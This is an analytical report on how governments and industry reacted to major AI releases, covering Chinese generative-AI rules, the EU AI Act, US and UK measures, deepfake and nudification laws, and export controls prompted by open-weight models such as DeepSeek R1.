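China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, signed a rule on AI-generated content on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The rule covers "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes it to official alarm at face-swapping videos. The regulator had published a draft in January 2022, and the rule took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers have to label generated content, review users' requests and the results, and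 register their algorithms with the government.

The name came from the internet company Tencent, which had large plans for AI-generated media and published a report in 2020 arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair label for the whole technology. Regulators adopted Tencent's milder term and its wide definition, which included written text, so a rule that began with fake videos technically covered most of what a chatbot does.

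Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, treats this as a regulation going out of date within days. The regulator did find its new rule inadequate. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, explains that a label makes sense on a fake video but does little about a chatbot's false statements, and that the rule applied only to services delivered over the internet. But the regulator kept the rule and added to it, which is why the next one came so fast.

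The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's launch, and took comments until 10 May. Seven government bodies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) contrasts the three months from draft to final text with the several years that China's legislature can take to pass a law. The final measures are called "interim", which marks them as an experiment that officials expect to revise.

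The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) rely heavily on older rules. They require providers to label images and video according to the deep-synthesis rule and to register their algorithms under a 2021 rule on recommendation systems. The new requirements concern training data, intellectual property and the accuracy of model output.

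The final measures were much softer than the draft, which had required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could guarantee. The final text calls for effective measures to make the content more accurate. Zou and Zhang report that comments from outside the government also led the regulator to drop some duties and to exempt services that companies do not offer to the public. ChatGPT had given officials a reason to regulate, but it also gave their critics an argument for regulating less. Wang Liming, a prominent Chinese law professor, argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically.

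In practice, China's control over developers tightened again. The register of algorithms was supposed to be a simple record, but during 2023 officials began refusing to register a model until they were satisfied it was safe, so registration worked like a licence. That October a standards body drafted tests for registration that would require less than 4% objectionable material in each training dataset and acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts. The register, which predated ChatGPT, was therefore a bigger obstacle to launching a chatbot than the measures that followed ChatGPT.

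The evidence that ChatGPT prompted the April draft is fairly strong. Sheehan traces the draft to ChatGPT's leap in performance and the public interest it aroused, and Cai, reporting for the South China Morning Post, also presented the draft as part of the worldwide response. But by then officials also had Chinese chatbots such as Baidu's to regulate, which they did not have after AlphaGo, so ChatGPT influenced the draft partly by spurring Chinese rivals.

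### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. An expert group had begun work in 2018, and in 2020 officials decided to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, according to the Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. A system that screens job applicants would face strict duties, but a spam filter would not. This approach works badly for a model that can do both. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advised the Commission, warned that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems.

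*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) gives the usual account, in which ChatGPT caught policymakers in Brussels off guard, and links the launch to significant changes in the Act. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, objects that the gap was already known and that work on closing it had started before the launch. Uuk has an interest in his version because he works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that pressed for these provisions, but the dates support him.

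| Date | Step towards rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission's proposal contains no duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2021 | The Future of Life Institute and others point out the gap |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council of national governments, suggests separate treatment |
| May 2022 | France, now in the chair, publishes an article on general-purpose AI |
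| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position, with provisions on general-purpose AI |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for foundation models |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding duties for these models |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
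| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce them begins |

The Council of the EU adopted its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) six days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for ChatGPT to have shaped it. The text therefore shows roughly what the EU would have had without ChatGPT. In effect, the governments agreed that general-purpose AI needed rules but put off writing them. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that companies built into high-risk ones, but only after a further legal act, for which the Commission would first have to consult and assess the impact.

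The European Parliament included rules for general-purpose AI in its draft of the AI Act, which it passed in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call it the first version to take full account of general-purpose AI. The draft put duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, however the models were used. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which mentions ChatGPT by name, developers of such systems would have to disclose that content was AI-generated, guard against illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

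Dragos Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot". He had argued before the launch that the law must cover such models. ChatGPT made that argument much easier to win, as AlphaGo had done for advocates of a Chinese AI programme.

ChatGPT also gave opponents of regulation European start-ups to defend, such as France's Mistral, which hoped to compete with OpenAI. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that several large countries, including France and Germany, asked at a technical meeting on 10 November 2023 for the planned rules on foundation models to be withdrawn. Parliament's representatives had walked out of talks over the same subject. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) explains the countries' objections as an attempt to spare these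 start-ups.

*Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (Reuters, 2023) describes a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Companies could choose whether to sign up, but the rules would bind those that did, with no penalties at first (The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*). The governments argued that the Act should govern applications of AI and not the technology itself, which had been the Commission's own principle in 2021.

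The Commission offered a compromise that kept stricter requirements for stronger models but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The timing favoured a deal. A failure in December could have sunk the entire Act, because Belgium was about to take over the Council's chair and Parliament faced elections in the summer. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours of the final talks, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. According to Euronews' *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* (2024), France kept its reservations until the ambassadors' vote in February 2024, but the vote was unanimous.

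In the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models owe only the last two. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider, whether or not the model is open, must also evaluate it, test it for weaknesses by attacking it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The three governments got part of what they wanted because the code is voluntary, but the duties themselves are legally binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

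ChatGPT very probably caused the AI Act's shift from a promise of later rules to direct duties on developers, and the attention to copyright and generated content. It did not cause the Act itself, the ranking of uses by risk, or the idea of covering general-purpose models. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT delayed the Act. The dispute over foundation models took up much of the autumn, but the final negotiations could not have started before Parliament took its position in June.

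The EU AI Act's newer duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, ahead of its older rules on high-risk uses. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that EU legislators have postponed those older rules to 2027 and 2028. The general-purpose duties still took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.

### The United States

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had been giving tutorials on AI in Washington for years, usually to a handful of congressional aides. After ChatGPT came out, lawmakers packed the room. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and suggested that the government license the most capable models. He also dined with more than 50 members of the House that month. In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, invited Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives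 to a closed meeting to discuss rules.

Congress was relying on the companies to explain the technology, even though they had an obvious interest in how it was explained. It also had no widely supported bill that ChatGPT's release could help pass. Schumer cited rivalry with China as a reason to hurry. He called China's regulations, which it had hurried because of an American product, a "wake up call" and warned against letting Beijing write the rules.

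The White House could act without Congress, though at first it could only make requests. In May 2023 it invited Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draw up their own safety promises. According to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the commerce secretary sent his company's list back and told it to add more. This led in July to a set of voluntary commitments that included testing by outsiders. The Deccan Herald pointed out that most of the companies were already doing this.

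President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch. Most of the order told federal agencies to write guidelines, studies and rules for their own use of AI. Its most direct demand on developers was that companies report their safety tests to the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model was then known to have used. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

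Biden used an existing power to impose that duty, as the Italian authority had with the GDPR. But the duty depended on the president's support, and his successor revoked the order in January 2025. The order is also weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the Chinese measures are. By the time officials drafted it, they had seen GPT-4, months of testimony, and a public letter from researchers and executives calling for a six-month pause in training stronger models. ChatGPT started that run of events, but no one can say how much it contributed to the order.

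In the summer of 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that is the closest US counterpart to the Garante, also began investigating how OpenAI handled user data. ChatGPT stayed online during the investigation. Congress has still not passed a general law on AI, and much of the legislative activity moved to the states, where legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, by Neuillé's count.

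### Britain

Britain had decided before ChatGPT that it did not want an AI law. A policy paper of July 2022 proposed that existing regulators should apply common principles to AI in their own fields, and a white paper of March 2023 kept to that plan. ChatGPT changed what ministers spent money on, but not the government's view of legislation. In April 2023 they announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which began to recruit researchers to test the models. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute.

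Britain also convened the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries attended, including the United States, which sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and China, which sent its vice minister of science and technology. They agreed on a twelve-paragraph statement about AI's "transformative" potential and the risk of "catastrophic" misuse, and planned to meet again the next year. The Deccan Herald called the outcome a deal to keep talking.

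That is a fair description of the text, which was not binding. But it understates the value of the testing body, which gave a government its own way to find out what new models can do. Like the American institute that became CAISI, that body has outlasted the wave of concern that led to its creation. However, it tests models with their developers' agreement and cannot order developers to do anything.

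### Why some governments were faster

Binding action came quickly where an agency already had powers or a legal text already existed. Italy's authority could act in four months because the law was already in place and one official could invoke it. China could act in eight and a half months because its regulator had a recent rule to extend and a register to enforce it. Biden's reporting requirement relied on a statute more than seventy years old. Britain, which had chosen not to draft a law, and the US Congress, which had none ready, produced no binding rule.

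The EU does not fit this pattern neatly. It had the most elaborate draft of the five but took the longest to put duties on developers. The draft saved writing time, but a parliament and 27 governments still had to agree on it, and ChatGPT had raised the stakes for all of them. China's regulator could consult, revise and issue its measures with the signatures of a few ministries. Five cases are too few to show how much of China's speed came from its earlier rule and how much from the lack of anyone able to block the new one. Italy and the EU are easier to compare because both acted under EU law. Italy used a finished statute to issue an order in four months, while the EU's unfinished one did not bind a developer until 2025.

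The rules made quickly were narrow in scope. The Italian authority protects personal data, so it treated ChatGPT as a privacy problem. The Chinese regulator controls online content, so its measures are mostly about what chatbots may write. Neither was set up to assess whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Of the five governments, only the EU still has binding duties from this period that directly address such dangers, and it agreed on them after a year of argument.

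| Government | Drafted or in force before ChatGPT | Added afterwards | Time from launch | Binding? | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The GDPR, with a national authority to enforce it | Order to stop processing data; nine conditions | 4 months | Yes | Order suspended after about four weeks; the GDPR remains |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis; algorithm register | Interim measures on generative AI | 4 months to a draft, 8½ to entry into force | Yes | Yes, as of Zou and Zhang's account of January 2025 |
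| EU | AI Act proposal; Council provisions on general-purpose AI | Direct duties for general-purpose models, stricter for systemic risk | 12 months to agreement, 32 to first duties | Yes; the code of practice is voluntary | Yes |
| United States | No general bill close to passing; the Defense Production Act | Voluntary commitments; Executive Order 14110 | 8 months; 11 months | Commitments no; the order's reporting duty yes | Order revoked in January 2025 |
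| Britain | Plan to rely on existing regulators | Taskforce, later an institute; Bletchley summit | 5 months; 11 months | No | The institute continues under a new name |

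## Video generators and laws against specific harms

After ChatGPT, governments argued about what a general-purpose model might do. Programs that make realistic video and pictures drew narrower complaints about fake nudes, copied film characters and false footage. These programs offer a good test of the common hypothesis that a demonstration of ability leads to rules only after somebody has been hurt, and that those rules cover the particular harm without affecting the speed of AI development. Birkland's definition of a focusing event is consistent with this hypothesis because it requires harm or the threat of it.

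### Sora from preview to closure

When OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024, it said it was showing the work early to get outside feedback and give the public a sense of what was coming. It also promised to consult policymakers and artists, and said that filters in any finished product would reject requests for sexual imagery or a celebrity's likeness.

Competitors learned more from the preview than they would have from a match or a set of test scores. OpenAI explained that Sora was a diffusion model, which starts from static noise and removes it over many steps, and that it combined this with a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Google announced a video generator, Veo, that May. In June the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou opened Kling, which used the same combination, to users in China. OpenAI began selling Sora in December, six months after Kuaishou released Kling. The dates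 alone don't show how much the preview sped up either rival's work, since Google had already published research on video generation.

In September 2025 OpenAI released a social media app built around a new model, Sora 2. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win attention, and perhaps advertising money, from TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. According to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026), the app was downloaded 100,000 times on its first day, although users needed an invitation, and downloads later passed a million. By January 2026 it had fallen out of the hundred most popular iPhone apps in the US.

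OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was discontinuing Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website and 24 September for the service that let other companies build on the model. No law forced the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes it to a shortage of computing power and to competition from Anthropic and Google, which led OpenAI to favour products for businesses. Competition thus drove both OpenAI's entry into the crowded video market and its exit. The research continues, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. Kuaishou, meanwhile, has kept releasing new versions of Kling.

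### Film studios and Seedance 2.0

Disney licensed its characters to OpenAI so that fans could make Sora videos with them and watch a selection on the streaming service Disney+, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*. Closing Sora meant winding down that $1 billion deal, according to Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*. Disney had also sued the image generator Midjourney and the Chinese AI company MiniMax.

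ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in mid-February 2026. A generated fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise soon circulated, along with clips of Marvel and Star Wars characters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, demanded that ByteDance stop. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained that the tool used its members' voices and likenesses without permission (TheWrap, *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*). Disney and Paramount Skydance sent legal threats. By 16 February ByteDance had said it would restrict the tool, but it did not explain how (IP Helpdesk, *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash*, 2026). Four days later the association sent ByteDance a formal cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance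 over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

The studios needed no new law for this because copyright already protected their characters. They got a promise within days, faster than any regulator in the ChatGPT cases. The threats may also have slowed ByteDance. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* (2026) suggests that the company could have used a later delay to add stronger safeguards, but that is the outlet's guess at a motive.

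### A proposal published on the day of the preview

On 15 February 2024, the day OpenAI announced Sora, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether the ban should extend to companies, such as AI platforms, that have reason to know customers are using their tools for such fraud. The shared date could make the proposal look like a response to Sora.

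The timing was a coincidence; the FTC had begun work on its impersonation rules in December 2021, published a first proposal in September 2022 and held a hearing in May 2023. It proposed extending the rules to the impersonation of individuals because of public comments and a surge in fraud complaints. It mentioned deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), but its examples were voice cloning and scams.

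The FTC's process for its proposal on AI impersonation was already two years old in January 2024, when an automated phone call imitated President Biden and told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Measures to Combat AI Impersonation Threats* (2024) calls the proposal a swift reaction to that call. The call came only weeks before the proposal, so it may have added urgency to the existing process.

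### Elliston Berry and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned from a friend's messages that somebody had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and two other girls into nudes. Within a day, fake pictures of nine girls were circulating at her school. A fellow student had sent them from Snapchat accounts. The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025) follows the case to the White House. Berry's mother began contacting state representatives and Senator Ted Cruz that December, and Cruz's office replied in April 2024. The Take It Down Act was introduced in Congress on 18 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites*.

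Kling also launched in June 2024, but Berry's case had begun before anyone outside OpenAI had seen Sora. Cruz called her "the impetus for this bill". President Trump signed the bill on 19 May 2025. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Cruz credited Berry and three other campaigners and mentioned no AI product.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, or to threaten to, whether the pictures are real or fake. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms that don't comply risk penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

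Even with an identified victim, it took nineteen months to get from the pictures to the signature, and the first version passed the Senate unanimously but never reached a vote in the House. Some of the legal groundwork already existed, since Congress had given victims a right to sue in 2022 and thirty states had laws on sexual deepfakes by the time of the signing. The bill also met little opposition. Only two House members voted against it, on the grounds that it could lead to censorship, and Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap endorsed it. Supporting it was probably easy for these companies because the act regulates what people publish and what platforms leave up, and does not limit how capable companies can make their image or video models.

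### Grok and the EU's ban on nudification

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI added image editing to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days, users were using it to digitally undress real women and girls in photographs. Estimates of the scale vary widely. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports a finding of at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million in eleven days (Dell'Omodarme, *EU, apps that “strip” people are under scrutiny*, 2026).

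In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant mostly to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The proposal contained no ban on such tools, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) points out. On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament asked for a ban, citing Grok, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Parliament's briefing for a debate on 20 January, *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), also mentioned Grok.

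In March the Commission acknowledged that the AI Act did not prohibit systems able to make this material. France and Spain pushed for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without it. Parliament adopted its position that month by 569 votes to 45. The amended law entered into force in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban became enforceable less than a year after the Grok update, much sooner than the AI Act's general-purpose duties reached developers after ChatGPT.

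Lawmakers named both a release and a scandal here, so this is the best-attributed case in the group. But the Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline for reviewing the Act's list of banned practices, so some kind of ban might have come up anyway, though probably later and without a bill already moving through Parliament that could include it.

The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. Users break it by deliberately making the material. According to the explanatory text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities"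 to generate images and video.

The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but few authorities were ready to impose it. In June, Soares (2026) found in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market, and those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. Markéta Gregorová, one of the members who negotiated the text, told Soares that the cost to most providers would be minimal because they already blocked such images. At the time, Grok was still producing sexualised fakes of famous women.

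### Labels without a victim

On 14 March 2025, four Chinese agencies issued measures that, from 1 September that year, require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Some labels must be visible to users, and others are stored in the file's data. The agencies had published a draft in September 2024, seven months after Sora's preview and three months after Kling's launch (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025).

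China's labelling measures carry out duties that already existed in its rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), although their timing would also fit a response to video generators. In an official statement reproduced by zgm.cn (2025), the regulator cited false information and public demand for tighter supervision as its reasons, without naming a product or a victim.

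The European Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 would have required people to disclose deepfakes, nearly three years before Sora. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the marks.

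### Harm and ability as triggers

| Rule | Reason officials gave | Had work begun before Sora's preview? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal on impersonation, February 2024 | Fraud complaints and public comments | Yes | Impersonators, and possibly suppliers of AI tools |
| China's labelling measures, March 2025 | False information and public demand | Yes, in earlier rules | Companies that generate or distribute content |
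| Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Named victims, above all Berry | Berry's mother had contacted Cruz | Publishers of the images, and platforms |
| EU nudification ban, July 2026 | Widespread abuse; Parliament also cited Grok | No | Providers and users of AI systems |
| EU labelling duties, from August 2026 | Risk of deception | Yes | Providers and users of generators |

Grok is the only case in which a release led to a rule. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, but xAI made the same ability available to everyone on a large social network. Sora's preview was far more impressive technically but had almost no outside users, and so no victims. For this kind of law, the number of people who can use a system seems to matter much more than what it can do.

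Labeling rules contradict the first half of the hypothesis, since China and the EU both made them binding without pointing to anyone who had been hurt. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which followed ChatGPT, contradict it more strongly because they are not narrow either. In each case, officials already had a text or a related rule to build on. The Take It Down Act and the nudification ban also built on earlier laws and a bill already moving through Parliament, but a victim or a scandal prompted lawmakers to act. Even then, somebody had to take up the issue, and Berry's mother waited four months for a reply from Cruz's office.

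The second half of the claim, about speed, holds up better. None of these rules limits research, training or computing power, though they can delay a product. A company that wants to sell an image generator in the EU now has to check beforehand that people cannot easily use it to undress strangers in images, which could delay a careless developer by weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers, then restricted it wherever such images are illegal. But researchers found that users could get round the restrictions, and nothing suggests that xAI slowed its work on the next model.

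The EU's nudification ban, a quick response to a scandal over one company's image tool, may have made it easier for legislators to give AI companies more time to comply with other rules. The ban was among the most popular parts of a package that mostly relaxed deadlines, and four governments had made it a condition for letting the package through. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticised the package's delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems for putting off important safeguards.

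## Open-weight models and the turn to export controls and bans

xAI could restrict Grok's image editor after the scandal because Grok ran on the company's own computers. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot do this, because other people hold the copies. One might expect lawmakers to respond with rules on what developers must check before they publish. Instead they have mostly restricted trade with China and the use of Chinese products.

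### What outsiders get

Published weights give competitors a working copy to build on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can also remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones. The report estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

A competitor needs more than the weights. Customers usually buy a service that includes computing capacity, software tools and contractual guarantees (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A large cloud company may therefore earn more from a published model than the small developer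 that made it.

### A leak, a letter and a review

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model and the model's potential use in fraud, malware and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They also distinguished the release from a product launch, writing that such models "will always be available to bad actors" (MediaPost, *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*).

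The letter had no legal force. Six weeks later Meta published a stronger model, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use it commercially for free.

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The government acted on an open-weight model six months later, but not because of any finding about misuse.

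### What investors learned from DeepSeek R1

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, but Taboga argues that its price mattered more. DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Stanford's AI Index had estimated that training GPT-4 cost $79 million.

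On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors reasoned that if good models were this cheap, AI companies would need fewer chips. The week's delay suggests that they reacted to the attention R1 was getting, since the model and its price were already public. Taboga adds that it was earnings season, so R1 may not account for the whole fall.

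Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone with enough hardware could measure how well the model worked and what it cost to run. But nobody could work out from the weights what DeepSeek had spent on training, and analysts later doubted its figures.

The investors were wrong about demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, use of the leading American closed models grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, but their share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23% because use of cheaper models grew faster.

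### Plans that were already made

Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, on 21 January, the day after DeepSeek published R1 and before the market fell. Builders were already at work on the plan's first site, in Abilene, Texas. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), some commentators suggested that DeepSeek had timed R1 to spoil Trump's inauguration or undercut Stargate. The dates are the only evidence for this, and to time the release against Stargate, DeepSeek would have had to know about the announcement in advance.

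Meta also announced its spending plans before the fall, when Zuckerberg gave a 2025 budget of $60–65 billion for data centres and other capital projects on 24 January, the last trading day before shares fell.

OpenAI's reaction is harder to dismiss. On 27 January Sam Altman praised R1 and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases", which is a plain statement of racing. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, four days later, but that was on schedule, since Altman had said on 17 January that it would come out in a couple of weeks. He may have brought other products forward, but outsiders don't know their original dates.

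### Bans on the app

Governments moved against DeepSeek's chatbot within days. The US Navy told its staff not to use it, on "security and ethical" grounds. Australia removed it from federal government devices on 4 February, and several US states removed it from theirs. Italy's privacy authority, which had stopped ChatGPT in 2023, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order came ten days after R1's release, whereas the 2023 order came four months after ChatGPT's.

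South Korea's privacy commission persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads from 15 February while it fixed its handling of personal data. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

All these measures dealt with an app that sent users' data to servers in China. An Italian company could still download R1 and run it in its own office without sending DeepSeek any data. That makes sense for privacy, but it does nothing about the misuse that worried Blumenthal and Hawley in 2023. On 29 January 2025, Hawley proposed a bill that would have gone further by banning imports of Chinese AI, including model weights. It has not become law.

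### Chip controls on both sides of the release

The Biden administration announced a new export rule on 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, extended its limits on advanced chips to much of the world and, for the first time, restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. BIS argued that sending such models abroad, even to an ally, made China more likely to get them. Two days after the announcement, Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) described the rule to Chinese readers as aimed at China.

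BIS issued the rule less than two weeks before R1's release, so it was not a response to R1. It could not have stopped R1 or similar models, because it covered American technology and exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply.

In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. Officials had discussed this in the week of the crash, but Biden's officials had already considered it. Both sides of the debate over export controls cited R1. Opponents noted that a Chinese company had come close to the frontier despite the controls. Supporters answered that DeepSeek had trained its model on H800 chips, which Nvidia sold to China before Washington restricted them, and that the controls should be tighter.

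R1 probably hastened the H20 decision, but the government agreed in July to allow the sales again. In September 2025, BIS also extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklist. It suspended that rule in November, during a trade truce with Beijing, and has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A government can always bargain away a rule directed at another country in talks with that country, which makes such a rule less durable than one about a hazard.

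The latest chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres abroad now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and exporters need one to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from getting round existing limits by renting chips remotely, and does not mention any AI model. But in July a White House official had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan 2026, *White House*), so K3 may have added to the pressure for the rule.

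### American companies publish too

On 31 January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). Altman's remark came eleven days after R1's release, so OpenAI's shift can be attributed to R1 with fair confidence. Taboga also counts Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models among the American responses, but both companies had already released models under those names in 2024.

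In July Altman postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI's researchers then retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model the company already sold. In this case OpenAI responded to a rival without dropping its tests, partly because it chose to release a model weaker than its best.

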